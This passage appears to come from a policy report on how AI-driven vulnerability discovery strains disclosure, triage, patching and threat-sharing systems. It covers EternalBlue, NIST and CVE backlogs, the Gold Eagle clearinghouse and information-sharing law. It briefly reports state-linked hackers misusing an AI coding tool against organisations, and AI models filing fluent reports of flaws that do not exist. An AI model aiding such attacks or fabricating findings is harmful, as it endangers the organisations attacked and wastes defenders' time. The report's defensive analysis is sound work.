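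Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published a similar process in 2018. The process starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. But GCHQ runs it, and the NCSC, which represents the defenders, is part of GCHQ.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The NSA's EternalBlue exploit attacked a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files across a network. It worked without a password, so malicious software could use it to spread from machine to machine. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used the exploit for more than five years, and that it had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft but decided not to report it.

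A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers announced in August 2016 that it had stolen NSA tools. The NSA eventually warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, the group published one of the tools, an exploit called EternalBlue. On 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The UK's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts and estimated that it led to more than 19,000 cancelled appointments. The US and UK governments blamed North Korea. In June, Russian military hackers used the same exploit in NotPetya, an attack the White House said caused billions of dollars of damage.

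Defenders of the NSA point out that a patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, but if the share of unpatched systems halves every 30 days, about 26% would still have been unpatched. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, operators would have had five years to install the fix. Microsoft also still supported Windows XP then, so those machines would have received the patch as part of regular support. But the NSA would have lost what former officials described as an extraordinary source of intelligence.

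EternalBlue became dangerous because somebody stole it, so the risks of keeping a flaw secret include theft as well as independent discovery. Using an exploit can also reveal it to others. The security company Symantec found in 2019 that a Chinese group had been using versions of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed the tools after observing an NSA attack.

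### Does AI weaken the case for keeping flaws?

A simple model shows what depends on AI. Suppose a secret flaw is worth v dollars a year to an agency. Others find it independently at a rate of λ per year, and a share a of them are attackers who use it. Thieves steal it from the agency at a rate of s per year, and an attack by either group causes damage D. The agency loses the flaw's value once anyone else finds or steals it, so keeping it is worthwhile only if

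v > (λa + s) × D.

RAND's rediscovery rate for flaws is 5.7% a year. At that rate, if half of the rediscoverers are attackers, the risk of theft is 2% a year, and an attack would cause $1 billion in damage, a flaw must be worth at least $48.5 million a year to justify keeping it secret. If AI makes rediscovery ten times as fast, that threshold rises to $305 million. The model leaves out attackers who learn about the flaw from its patch, but they are a problem no matter when the patch comes out.

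AI also makes a stockpile less necessary, because an agency that can find new flaws quickly can replace the ones it gives up. The arguments for keeping flaws are weaker but not negligible. If attackers can find many other flaws, fixing one may prevent little damage, which lowers D. If defenders use AI to repair most of the easy flaws, flaws become scarcer and more valuable to spies. A maker with a large backlog may take months to act on a report while more people learn about the flaw.

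On balance, AI weakens the case for keeping secret any flaw that widely available models can find. Agencies can check whether a flaw falls in this group by repeatedly running the best public and open-weight models on the same code. If one of the models finds the flaw, the agency should report it. If none does, the agency can rely on that result only until the next strong model appears. Because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, a yearly review is too slow.

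The US process would also have difficulty handling the number of flaws AI can find. A board that settles disputes one flaw at a time can handle dozens a year, but a single model may find thousands. If officials use their 30 days of early access under Executive Order 14409 to search widely used software, they will need to automatically report most of the flaws they find and send only the exceptions to the board.

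### When the list of flaws is itself a target

An attacker who obtains a list of unfixed flaws does not have to find them. cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* says the EU's reporting system creates "an extraordinary target", though it also says the system has defensive value. In an October 2023 open letter, more than 50 security experts raised the same concern, warning that dozens of agencies would hold details of unpatched flaws and might misuse them for surveillance.

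Attackers have broken into such stores before. In 2015 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, disclosed that an intruder had used a stolen password to read its private bug reports. The reports covered 53 severe flaws, ten of which were unpatched at the time, and Mozilla believed the intruder had used one of the flaws to attack Firefox users. Hackers also entered Microsoft's internal bug database in 2013, according to a later Reuters investigation, although Microsoft found no evidence that they had used the information in other attacks. In early 2024 intruders broke into two systems at a government agency, CISA, through flaws in a commercial product.

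The EU's first safeguard is that it collects fewer flaw reports. VulnCheck counted about 260 flaws in 2025 that attackers exploited on or before the day they were published. If each stays unpatched for 34 days after detection, the average for zero-days, about 24 are unpatched worldwide at any time. A system like China's would hold many more. If makers reported 10,000 flaws a year and took 52 days to fix each one, the average for flaws Project Zero reported in 2021, the ministry would hold about 1,400 unfixed flaws at any time.

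The EU also asks for only general information before a fix exists, and the Act calls for strict security protocols and need-to-know sharing for flaws without a remedy. Keeping the information general offers less protection than it used to, because a strong model may find a flaw from the product's name and a general description. The Commission's rules allow a delay when a report contains enough information to build an exploit, but to judge whether a report does, national teams now have to consider what a model could do with it as well as what a person could.

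ENISA had the platform tested before launch with national teams and selected manufacturers, and the security company AISLE (2026) reviewed its code with AI. If intruders get in, teams can stop forwarding reports through the platform, but that helps only once somebody notices the break-in, and it cannot recover what was already copied. Deleting technical details from the shared system as soon as they are no longer needed would reduce what intruders could steal.

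Because some risk of a leak remains, collecting reports without acting on them makes matters worse. Suppose a report has a 2% chance of leaking soon after the maker files it, and a leak would make attacks on the flaw ten times as frequent until the patch arrives. Reporting alone then raises the expected number of attacks by 18%. To offset this, officials must help operators shield at least 15% of vulnerable systems, or 31% if the chance of a leak is 5%.

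Neither calculation accounts for governments deliberately using the reports they receive. The 2023 letter called for an explicit ban on using them for intelligence, surveillance or attack, but the Act's reporting articles contain none. A national team can temporarily withhold a report from its counterparts on security grounds, and those articles don't stop it from passing the information to its own country's intelligence agencies. An explicit ban would be hard to enforce in secret agencies, but it would give the team's staff a legal reason to refuse to share reports with them.

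## Sorting reports and producing fixes at the new volume

A vulnerability report protects nobody until someone turns it into a patch. Before that, someone has to check that the flaw is real, find out whether anyone else has already reported it, judge how urgent it is and pass the report to a person who knows the code. Reports can pile up at any of these steps, and they have done so since AI models began producing them in bulk.

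### Why faster discovery can just lengthen the queue

Suppose the team behind an open-source program can spend 40 hours a week on security. Checking a report takes one hour. Half of the reports turn out to be wrong or duplicates, and each of the others takes another seven hours to fix and test.

| Reports per week | Hours spent checking | Flaws fixed per week | Real flaws added to the backlog per week |
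|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 30 | 1.4 | 13.6 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 20 |

The team keeps up with eight reports a week. With 20, it fixes fewer flaws because checking the reports takes half its time, and with 40 it fixes none.

If a clearinghouse did all the checking, the team could spend its 40 hours on repairs and fix 5.7 flaws a week. If finders reported 10 real flaws a week, the backlog after half a year would be about 111. If they reported 20 a week, the backlog would be about 371, and the team would still have fixed only 149.

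A team can also prevent many attacks by fixing the most dangerous flaws first, even if it fixes no more flaws than before. With 111 flaws waiting, a new one waits about 20 weeks if the team fixes them in the order they arrived. If one flaw in 20 is dangerous and the team can tell which ones are, it can fix those within days and let the others wait.

Anthropic's reports to open-source projects follow this pattern. In July 2026, Moussouris reported in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that 97 flaws had been patched out of nearly 1,600 valid reports, and complained that the company's public dashboard was out of date. By early November the share patched had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched had roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

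### The public catalogues

The public records of flaws also have a queue. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that CVE had published more than 67,000 new entries in 2026 by mid-September. At that pace, the year's total will be about 94,000. Forecasters cited by Just Security had expected 50,000, before accounting for new AI models.

A CVE entry may not give a flaw's severity or list exactly which products it affects. The US standards agency NIST adds these details in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a process it calls enrichment. It enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year (NIST, 2026). It still fell behind, because submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. At its 2025 rate, it would cover fewer than half of the entries for 2026.

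On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every entry in its National Vulnerability Database. "Our ability to keep up is just not there", NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference that day, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). According to AlgeriaTech, NIST now gives priority to flaws in the KEV catalogue, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software", such as programs with special privileges or control over a network. NIST aims to enrich the KEV flaws within one business day. Other entries still appear in the database, but NIST labels them "lowest priority". It also moved its backlog of entries from before March 2026, which had been building up since early 2024, into a "Not Scheduled" category.

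This triage is sensible because NIST had never let KEV flaws into the backlog and attackers use few of the others. But the priorities reflect the federal government's needs. If a hospital relies on specialised scanning software that no federal agency uses, a serious flaw in it may get no NIST analysis until attackers have exploited it. NIST has also stopped routinely giving its own severity score when the organisation that issued the CVE number has provided one. That organisation is often the software's maker, which may prefer a low score. Users who notice a particular flaw can email NIST to request an analysis, but NIST may not analyse flaws that nobody raises.

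In August, NIST asked the public how to modernise the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) for AI-driven research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). In response, *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek) proposed four structural changes meant to rebuild the whole CVE system.

CISA, which sponsors CVE, published a plan in September to improve the quality of its entries. Tom Alrich, who works on software identifiers, told Starks that the plan ignored the biggest problem. A growing share of new entries do not identify the affected software in machine-readable form, so scanning tools cannot automatically match them to the programs an operator has installed. Caitlin Condon of VulnCheck said CISA could already measure many of the signs of success the plan proposes but does not publish the results.

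CVE's funding is more secure than it was. The non-profit MITRE runs the programme under a contract with CISA, which came within a day of expiring in April 2025. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* valued the contract at $57.8 million and reported that CISA had used an option to extend it until March 2026. In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, Hartman, a CISA official, blamed contract administration and denied any shortage of money. CISA and MITRE have since negotiated a new contract. According to CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026), CVE now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget instead of competing for leftover funds. The new contract's terms are secret, and MITRE has refused to show them even to a member of CVE's board.

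Congress may give the CVE programme a firmer legal basis. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (Nextgov/FCW, 2026) described a proposal in June to place CVE within CISA by law and require a modernisation plan with NIST. *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that officials warned against rules that would make the programme less adaptable. Some Europeans want to depend less on Washington and have discussed changing the Cyber Resilience Act to refer to identifiers managed by ENISA. Having two numbering systems would protect against the loss of either, but someone would have to match their entries, which CVE was created to avoid.

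### What maintainers receive

Most reports reach a maintainer long before they reach a catalogue. Until 2024, more than 15% of the reports submitted to the bug bounty for curl, a data transfer program built into billions of devices, described genuine flaws. In 2025 fewer than 5% did, and many of the others were what curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, calls AI slop, meaning fluent descriptions of flaws that do not exist. If each report takes the team two hours to check, finding a genuine flaw takes about 13 hours when 15% of reports are genuine and 40 hours when 5% are. Stenberg ended the bounty in January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit worthless reports.

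Yet Stenberg had also seen AI used well. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers sent curl a long list of possible faults found with AI-based code analysers, and it led to about 50 fixes, mostly of minor bugs. The list was useful because a skilled person had chosen the tools and looked at the results.

By the spring of 2026, AI models had improved, and correct reports had become a larger burden than false ones. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, said that the kernel's security team had gone from receiving two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five or ten a day. Most were now correct, so the team had to bring in more maintainers. It also began to see duplicates every day, as different people found the same flaw with similar tools. Filtering out false reports does little to reduce this load, but merging duplicates helps.

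### Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), assigned much of this work to a clearinghouse. The order gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to set it up, in consultation with the national cyber director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse is to keep participants from duplicating each other's scans, find and confirm flaws, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing the patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily.

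The administration launched the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, twelve days late. Reports enter through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CERT/CC already used for coordinated disclosure. Software is supposed to sort and rank the reports before CERT/CC's staff decide which to take up with vendors. In The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a White House official said engineers from industry and government would then help fix the flaws. The government also planned to search for flaws itself, using models such as Mythos.

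Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix a flaw (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026). It also does not replace existing channels. CISA's August guidance, summarised in the law firm Wiley's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), still directs ordinary reports to VINCE and reserves the new tools for bulk AI-generated reports.

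Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that Gold Eagle is unnecessary because Congress had already given CISA the job of telling operators about flaws. He said the administration should rebuild the agency's staff and partnerships instead. CISA helps run Gold Eagle, so his objection is to Treasury's leadership and CISA's reduced capacity. That capacity fell further in the autumn, when Lindsey Cerkovnik, CISA's head of vulnerability response, was preparing to leave, according to *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Treasury has links to the large banks that were among the first users of Mythos, but it has no comparable history with researchers and maintainers.

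Moussouris accepts that a clearinghouse could be useful but doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts, and expects reports to wait for weeks or months without more money. Spending an hour checking each of the roughly 94,000 CVE entries expected this year would take about 55 full-time analysts. Software can reduce that number, but people still have to handle the doubtful cases. Researchers outside the clearinghouse will also keep searching whatever code they like and sending reports straight to maintainers, so it can realistically prevent duplicate searches only among government agencies and other participants.

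A central ranking of flaws also has limits. CISA's patching rules use four criteria, and Moussouris argues that two or three of them depend on the organisation applying them. A flaw may be urgent for a bank that exposes the affected program to the internet but trivial for a hospital that keeps it on an isolated machine. A central ranking can warn of flaws under attack, but each operator has to adjust the rest of the list to suit its own systems.

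Dan Lorenc of Chainguard makes a stronger case for Gold Eagle, based on how the government can advise those who run vulnerable software. Lorenc considers worries about false reports somewhat outdated, because organisations have learned to use the new models well, and does not expect people who find vulnerabilities to go to the government first. But Lorenc sees an important public role in "telling people about a vulnerability and then telling them what action they can take". A water company may not know that its control system contains a faulty open-source library, or may be unable to install the patch without stopping the pumps. A government that knows what foreign hackers are attacking can tell the company which fault to deal with first and how to protect the system until then. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quotes Bob Costello, a former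 CISA official, who also expects small operators and local governments to gain the most.

It is still unclear whether any of this is happening. The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and ranking flaws, but gave no numbers. The administration does not appear to have since published figures on reports received, duplicates removed, time to a fix or patches delivered. Moussouris had urged it to record remediation rates and patching times before starting, because without a baseline nobody can tell whether the programme helped. Officials could still reconstruct that baseline from VINCE's earlier cases. Participation is also uncertain, since companies may hesitate to hand over unfixed flaws without clear legal protection.

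### Three industry hubs

The software industry set up three hubs of its own within about a month of Gold Eagle's launch.

| Hub | Run by | Main work, according to Moussouris |
|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Coordinating disclosure |
| Athena | Chainguard | Organising findings |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Selling fixes |

Akrites is the closest to Gold Eagle's coordinating role, and the Linux Foundation already has working relationships with maintainers that Treasury lacks. Lightwell handles the slowest part of the queue, and its customers' payments give it money for engineers, which volunteer projects seldom have. But the public benefits only if the fixes also go back into the original code. Otherwise, everyone else's copies keep the flaw. Chainguard has a similar conflict of interest, as it showed when it released the PHP2Shell fix early to its own customers.

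Having several hubs can also recreate the duplication they are supposed to remove. If three finders each report the same flaw to a different hub, the maintainer may receive it three times unless the hubs compare lists. Lorenc says the organisers hope to work together and expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". A shared record of the reports already sent to each maintainer would be more useful than a fifth place to send them, though it would be another tempting target for attackers.

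### AI as a writer of patches

Sorting makes better use of the hours available for repairs, and AI might make each repair quicker. The US military research agency DARPA tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that ended in August 2025. In the final, systems built by seven teams worked without human help on open-source programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced patches for 11 of them. On average, a task cost about $152 and the systems took 45 minutes to submit a patch.

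Those are impressive figures for models that are now well over a year old. But they combine the successes of all seven teams, so no single system did as well. The $152 also doesn't include the time a maintainer would need to review the patch.

A patch can pass a test and still be wrong. The hospital program described at the start had a file routine that let visitors fetch any file. A model might patch it by blocking the exact characters used in the sample attack. That attack would then fail and doctors could still open their scans, but an attacker could get through by writing the same characters in another encoding. A cruder patch might refuse every file name containing a full stop, which would block the attack but also stop doctors from opening their scans.

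On Meta's AutoPatchBench, released in April 2025, models of that time often wrote patches that stopped a program from crashing on the known bad input. Most of these patches failed when Meta tested the patched program with new inputs and compared its behaviour with that of a correctly repaired version. Evaluations that check only for the original crash therefore overstate how many bugs a model has fixed.

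Maintainers also judge whether code is readable, fits the rest of the program and avoids new problems. In March 2026 the evaluation organisation METR published a study in which maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed automated tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of them, even after METR adjusted for their rejection of some human-written changes. Most of the AI-written changes fixed ordinary bugs, and the models dated from 2024 and 2025. Current models should do better, but the study shows why a test score is a poor guide to how many patches a project will accept.

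Google's AI agent CodeMender offers direct evidence that open-source projects accept AI-written fixes. In the six months to October 2025, it contributed 72 security fixes, some to projects with millions of lines of code. Google's researchers reviewed every patch before sending it, which kept bad patches away from maintainers but limited output to about 12 a month. Google did not report how many patches its staff or the maintainers rejected, so the success rate is unknown.

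Anthropic now attaches a suggested patch to its reports when it can, yet most of the flaws it has reported remain unpatched. Some maintainers may have rejected the suggestions, and others may not have opened the reports. Well-staffed projects do much better. In April 2026, a single version of Firefox included Mozilla's fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, someone else has already checked the reports and the team takes three hours to review each patch an AI suggests. A good patch saves the team four of the seven hours it would have spent on its own fix, while a bad one wastes the three hours of review. The suggestions therefore save time overall only if more than about 43% of them are good. To keep up with 10 real flaws a week, the team can spend an average of no more than four hours on each, so about 86% of the patches must be good.

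This assumes that the team spots every bad patch. If it accepts one by mistake, it closes the report while the flaw remains, and attackers can study the failed repair for hints. The finder can reduce that risk by sending the exploit, a test that fails on the old code, and evidence that a separate tool has tried to bypass the patch. These take more computing but save the maintainer's time, which is scarcer.

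### Paying the people who accept the fixes

Some volunteers have begun to refuse the work of handling security reports. In 2025 Nick Wellnhofer, the maintainer of libxml2, a library that many programs use to read structured documents, announced that security reports would no longer get special treatment, because they took hours of unpaid time each week. Wellnhofer later stepped down. FFmpeg's developers argued that Google is rich enough to send patches or money along with its reports of flaws found by its AI, and should do so.

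Paying open-source maintainers has a precedent. In 2014, when researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a severe flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, although much of the web relied on it. Technology companies then paid for more developers through a Linux Foundation fund. A 2020 study by James Walden found large improvements in how the project worked. Heartbleed also brought OpenSSL new volunteers and public attention, so the improvements cannot be credited to the money alone. A 2024 survey by the company Tidelift found that paid maintainers were 55% more likely to follow important security and maintenance practices. But Tidelift sells paid maintenance, and better-run projects may find it easier to attract money.

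Germany has gone furthest with public funds. Its Sovereign Tech Agency had invested more than €23 million in about 60 open-source technologies by late 2024, and has since begun paying some maintainers directly. In the United States, section 2(e) of Executive Order 14409 told officials to look for grant money for applicants "developing advanced AI vulnerability detection". Such grants would increase the number of reports to sort and fix, but the section does not mention money for repairs.

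The sums needed are not large by government standards. If each of the 4,458 unpatched flaws that Anthropic had reported by November took seven hours to fix, the work would take about 18 person-years and cost $2.7 million at $150,000 a year. At a full working week each, it would take about 100 person-years and cost $15 million. For comparison, Anthropic's own open-source fund is $35 million. These estimates cover only one company's reports through November, but even several times as much would be a small part of a national cybersecurity budget.

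Finding people who can do the work is harder. A newcomer may need months to learn the code of a project like PHP, and takes up the existing maintainers' time while learning. Grants therefore work fastest when they pay people who already know the code to spend more time on it, although some volunteers have other jobs and do not want a second employer. Moussouris would require companies that sell software to contribute a share of their profits to the open-source libraries they use, which would place the cost on those who benefit most. Direct grants to the most widely used projects could start sooner, because a levy would take time to pass into law and officials would have to work out which libraries each product contains.

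## Sharing information about attacks and misuse between AI developers and defenders

While maintainers work on a fix, operators can often block an attack if someone tells them what to look for. If a hospital finds that intruders are controlling one of its servers from a particular internet address, other hospitals can block that address within minutes. AI developers have become a source of such warnings because they have records of the requests criminals send to their models over the internet, though not of requests to open-weight models that criminals run on their own machines.

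### What there is to share

| Information | Who holds it | Who needs it | How long it stays useful | What discourages sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical traces of an attack, such as addresses and malicious files | Victims, security companies, AI developers | Operators' security teams | Hours to weeks | Lawsuits, regulators, personal data in the records |
| Accounts of how criminals use a model | AI developers | Other developers, security companies, police | Months | Users' privacy, bad publicity |
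| Warnings that a coming model will be much better at hacking | AI developers, government testers | Software makers, operators, governments | Until similar models are widely available | Trade secrets, antitrust law |
| Reports of a developer's own incidents | The developer | The organisations affected, other developers, regulators | Hours for those affected, years for the lessons | Liability, reputation |

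Technical traces of an attack lose their value fastest. In its 2015 report on data breaches, Verizon found that three quarters of the attacks it tracked spread from the first victim to the second within a day, and more than 40% within an hour. A warning that takes a day to arrive is too late for most second victims. AI agents make traces go out of date even faster, because they can rewrite their tools and switch addresses for each target. A description of the attacker's method stays useful longer. Knowing that attackers usually get in through exposed login details, for example, still helps defenders after the attackers have changed every address.

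Warnings about new capabilities can come much earlier. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee that researchers had forecast in early 2025 that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80%, and Mythos Preview then scored 93%. Meserole, who heads the industry body Frontier Model Forum, concluded that the new models should not have surprised policymakers. But a water company cannot learn from a forecast of programming scores which of its systems a model could break into. A developer that has tested an unreleased model can say more, though doing so may reveal its plans to rivals. Developers could also break antitrust law if they used such talks to agree on release dates.

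### Sector centres

In 1998 the US government began encouraging each critical industry to set up an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), and the banks founded theirs in 1999. Members report attacks to the centre, whose staff remove identifying details and warn the others. Some collection is automatic. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) describes an Energy Department programme that uses devices at the edge of companies' networks to gather and share signs of attack.

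Members of an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) can benefit from other members' reports without sending any themselves, so they are tempted not to contribute. The economists Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn modelled this free-rider problem in 2003 and concluded that firms need an extra incentive to share. There is little public evidence on whether ISAC members suffer less damage than other firms, partly because the centres keep their records confidential. Firms that join also probably have better security teams to begin with, which makes a fair comparison difficult.

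Paying for threat information does not guarantee good coverage either. In 2020, Bouwman and colleagues compared the traces that two leading commercial providers had collected on 22 hacking groups both claimed to follow. On average, only 2.5% to 4% of the traces overlapped, and the slower provider got the shared ones about a month after the other. Companies have good reason to pool information because no single company sees most of what attackers do, but many traces are useless after a month.

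### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA created the Automated Indicator Sharing service in 2016 to meet a requirement of the 2015 information-sharing law. Participants exchange machine-readable "indicators", such as malicious addresses, for free. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, gives figures on the service.

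| Year | Indicators and defensive measures shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

Half the participants in CISA's threat-sharing service left in 2021, and the volume of shared indicators collapsed a year later. The inspector general's 2024 investigation traced most of the collapse to a single federal agency, which had stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns about moving its data into the system, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. FedScoop's *CISA's outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the number of indicators in the federal collection fell from about 9.5 million to 414,000 in one year. CISA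 had also paused recruiting participants in May 2022, two months after finishing an upgrade of the service, and never explained why. At least one major organisation learned of the service only through its own research. CISA could not tell the investigators what the service had cost.

Most of the recovery in 2024 came from one security platform that joined in March. It supplied 89% of the public collection and 83% of the federal one, with more than 4 million entries in each. If these were largely the same entries, the total counts most of them twice. Without the platform, the total for the year would have been at most about 2.3 million.

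Volume is also a poor measure of usefulness. DHS OIG (2022) found limited progress in improving the quality of the information even in 2020, the service's busiest year. By 2024 the public collection was receiving more than 12,000 entries a day. If 1% of them pointed to harmless traffic, a security team would have about 120 false leads a day. Commerce Department staff told inspectors that many entries lacked the context needed to judge whether they were still relevant. A Treasury team said information from CISA arrived weeks or months after the attackers had been active.

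*Cybersecurity* (2025), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, is more favourable and concludes that the 2015 law helped sharing. But it mainly assesses whether agencies wrote the required policies and built the tools, and contains little about whether these stopped any attacks. The inspector general approached 135 participants in the service, and the only 10 who gave feedback called it useful. The service costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant.

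### Warning one victim at a time

CISA has had more promising results with a much smaller scheme. Ransomware gangs often spend hours or days inside a network before they encrypt anything. Romans's *Getting Ahead of the Ransomware Epidemic* introduced a service for warning victims during this time. Researchers and internet companies report early signs of a break-in to CISA, whose staff contact the victim directly.

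CISA sent more than 2,100 of these warnings in 2024. DeGrazia reports in *CISA's Pre-Ransomware Notification and You* that the total since late 2022 is more than 4,300, and that they potentially prevented $9 billion in damage, or about $2.1 million per warning. These savings are CISA's own estimate, and nobody knows how many victims would have caught the intruders anyway. Even if 19 out of 20 warnings made no difference, the rest would have saved about $450 million at the same average. A direct warning also avoids the main problem with bulk indicators, because it alerts a particular organisation to a break-in on its own network.

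### What compulsory notices have achieved

Sharing through these schemes is voluntary. The best evidence on compulsory disclosure comes from US state laws that require companies to tell customers when someone has stolen their personal data. Because states passed these laws at different times, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. Using data for 2002 to 2009, they found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. Breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts, so the laws prevented only about 2% of the total.

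*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) found that the effect of these laws depends on who receives the notice. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, notifying customers had little effect, but requiring companies to notify state regulators as well cut reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that also covered low-risk breaches increased those reports by 4%, perhaps because people who receive many unimportant notices stop reading them. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no reduction in breaches or later misuse of data, and suggested that inconsistent rules and poor publicity were the reasons.

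These results give little reason to expect much from disclosure alone. A customer who receives a letter can do little about a company's security, while a regulator can investigate and demand changes. Reports of AI incidents are likewise more useful if they go to someone who can act on them.

### How AI developers share today

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI publish reports on how criminals and governments misuse AI. In November 2025, Anthropic described a campaign in which hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic had detected the campaign in mid-September. It closed the accounts and notified affected organisations and the authorities during a ten-day investigation, but didn't inform the public until about two months after detection. Security researchers complained that the report contained no technical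 traces that other organisations could look for on their own networks. Publishing these traces would have shown the attackers what Anthropic knew, but sharing them privately with defenders could reduce that risk.

A developer sees only what attackers ask its own model to do. If it closes a criminal's account, the criminal can open one with a competitor, so developers also need to warn each other. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of advanced models. xAI and the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models are not members.

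Meserole wants the government to use such existing channels instead of creating new ones, and to concentrate on warnings that people can act on. The history of CISA's indicator service supports that focus. Meserole also says companies need clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law lets them tell each other, and on when the public could obtain what they tell officials. The Forum represents the companies that would benefit from such guidance, but Justice Department officials also told the inspectors general that some companies fear sharing threat information could raise antitrust problems or lead to trouble with regulators. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the Forum's agreement works because the exchanges are private.

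### The 2015 information-sharing law

The 2015 information-sharing law addresses some of these fears for companies that share threat information with the government or each other. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) lists the law's main protections. Companies that follow the rules are protected from lawsuits and antitrust claims over the sharing and do not lose legal privilege, and what they give the government is exempt from freedom of information requests. In return, they must remove personal information unrelated to the threat.

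Congress has let these protections lapse twice, from 30 September to mid-November 2025 and again on 30 January 2026. On 3 February, President Trump signed a renewal that applied retroactively to the gaps and ran until 30 September 2026 (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill then moved the deadline to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). As of early December, the law is still in force but has only days left.

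Retroactive renewal does not help a lawyer who must decide during a lapse whether a company may share information. After the first lapse, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) advised companies to check immediately whether they could continue sharing. A security executive quoted in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026) said some companies stopped until the protections returned. Cybersecurity Dive noted that companies that had stopped sharing might not resume for a two-month extension. These accounts do not show how much sharing fell. CISA could publish the number of indicators it received in October 2025, but a government shutdown began the day after the law expired, so the figures would reflect both the lapse and the shutdown.

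In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to extend the information-sharing law for ten years through the annual defence bill, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). Only the House version of the bill includes this extension. The Trump administration also wants a simple extension. *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that experts in a new GAO report on AI and cybersecurity favour a long-term renewal.

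The main obstacle to a long renewal is Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. He will support one only with new limits on CISA, whose earlier work on disinformation he considers a threat to free speech. The Biden administration denied that this work had restricted speech and said the work had already ended. Civil liberties groups opposed the original law because they feared it would give the government people's private data. Officials at all seven agencies told the inspectors general that they knew of no harm to anyone's privacy, and senior prosecutors could not recall using the shared information as evidence. These are the agencies' own accounts, but they are better evidence than the predictions made in 2015.

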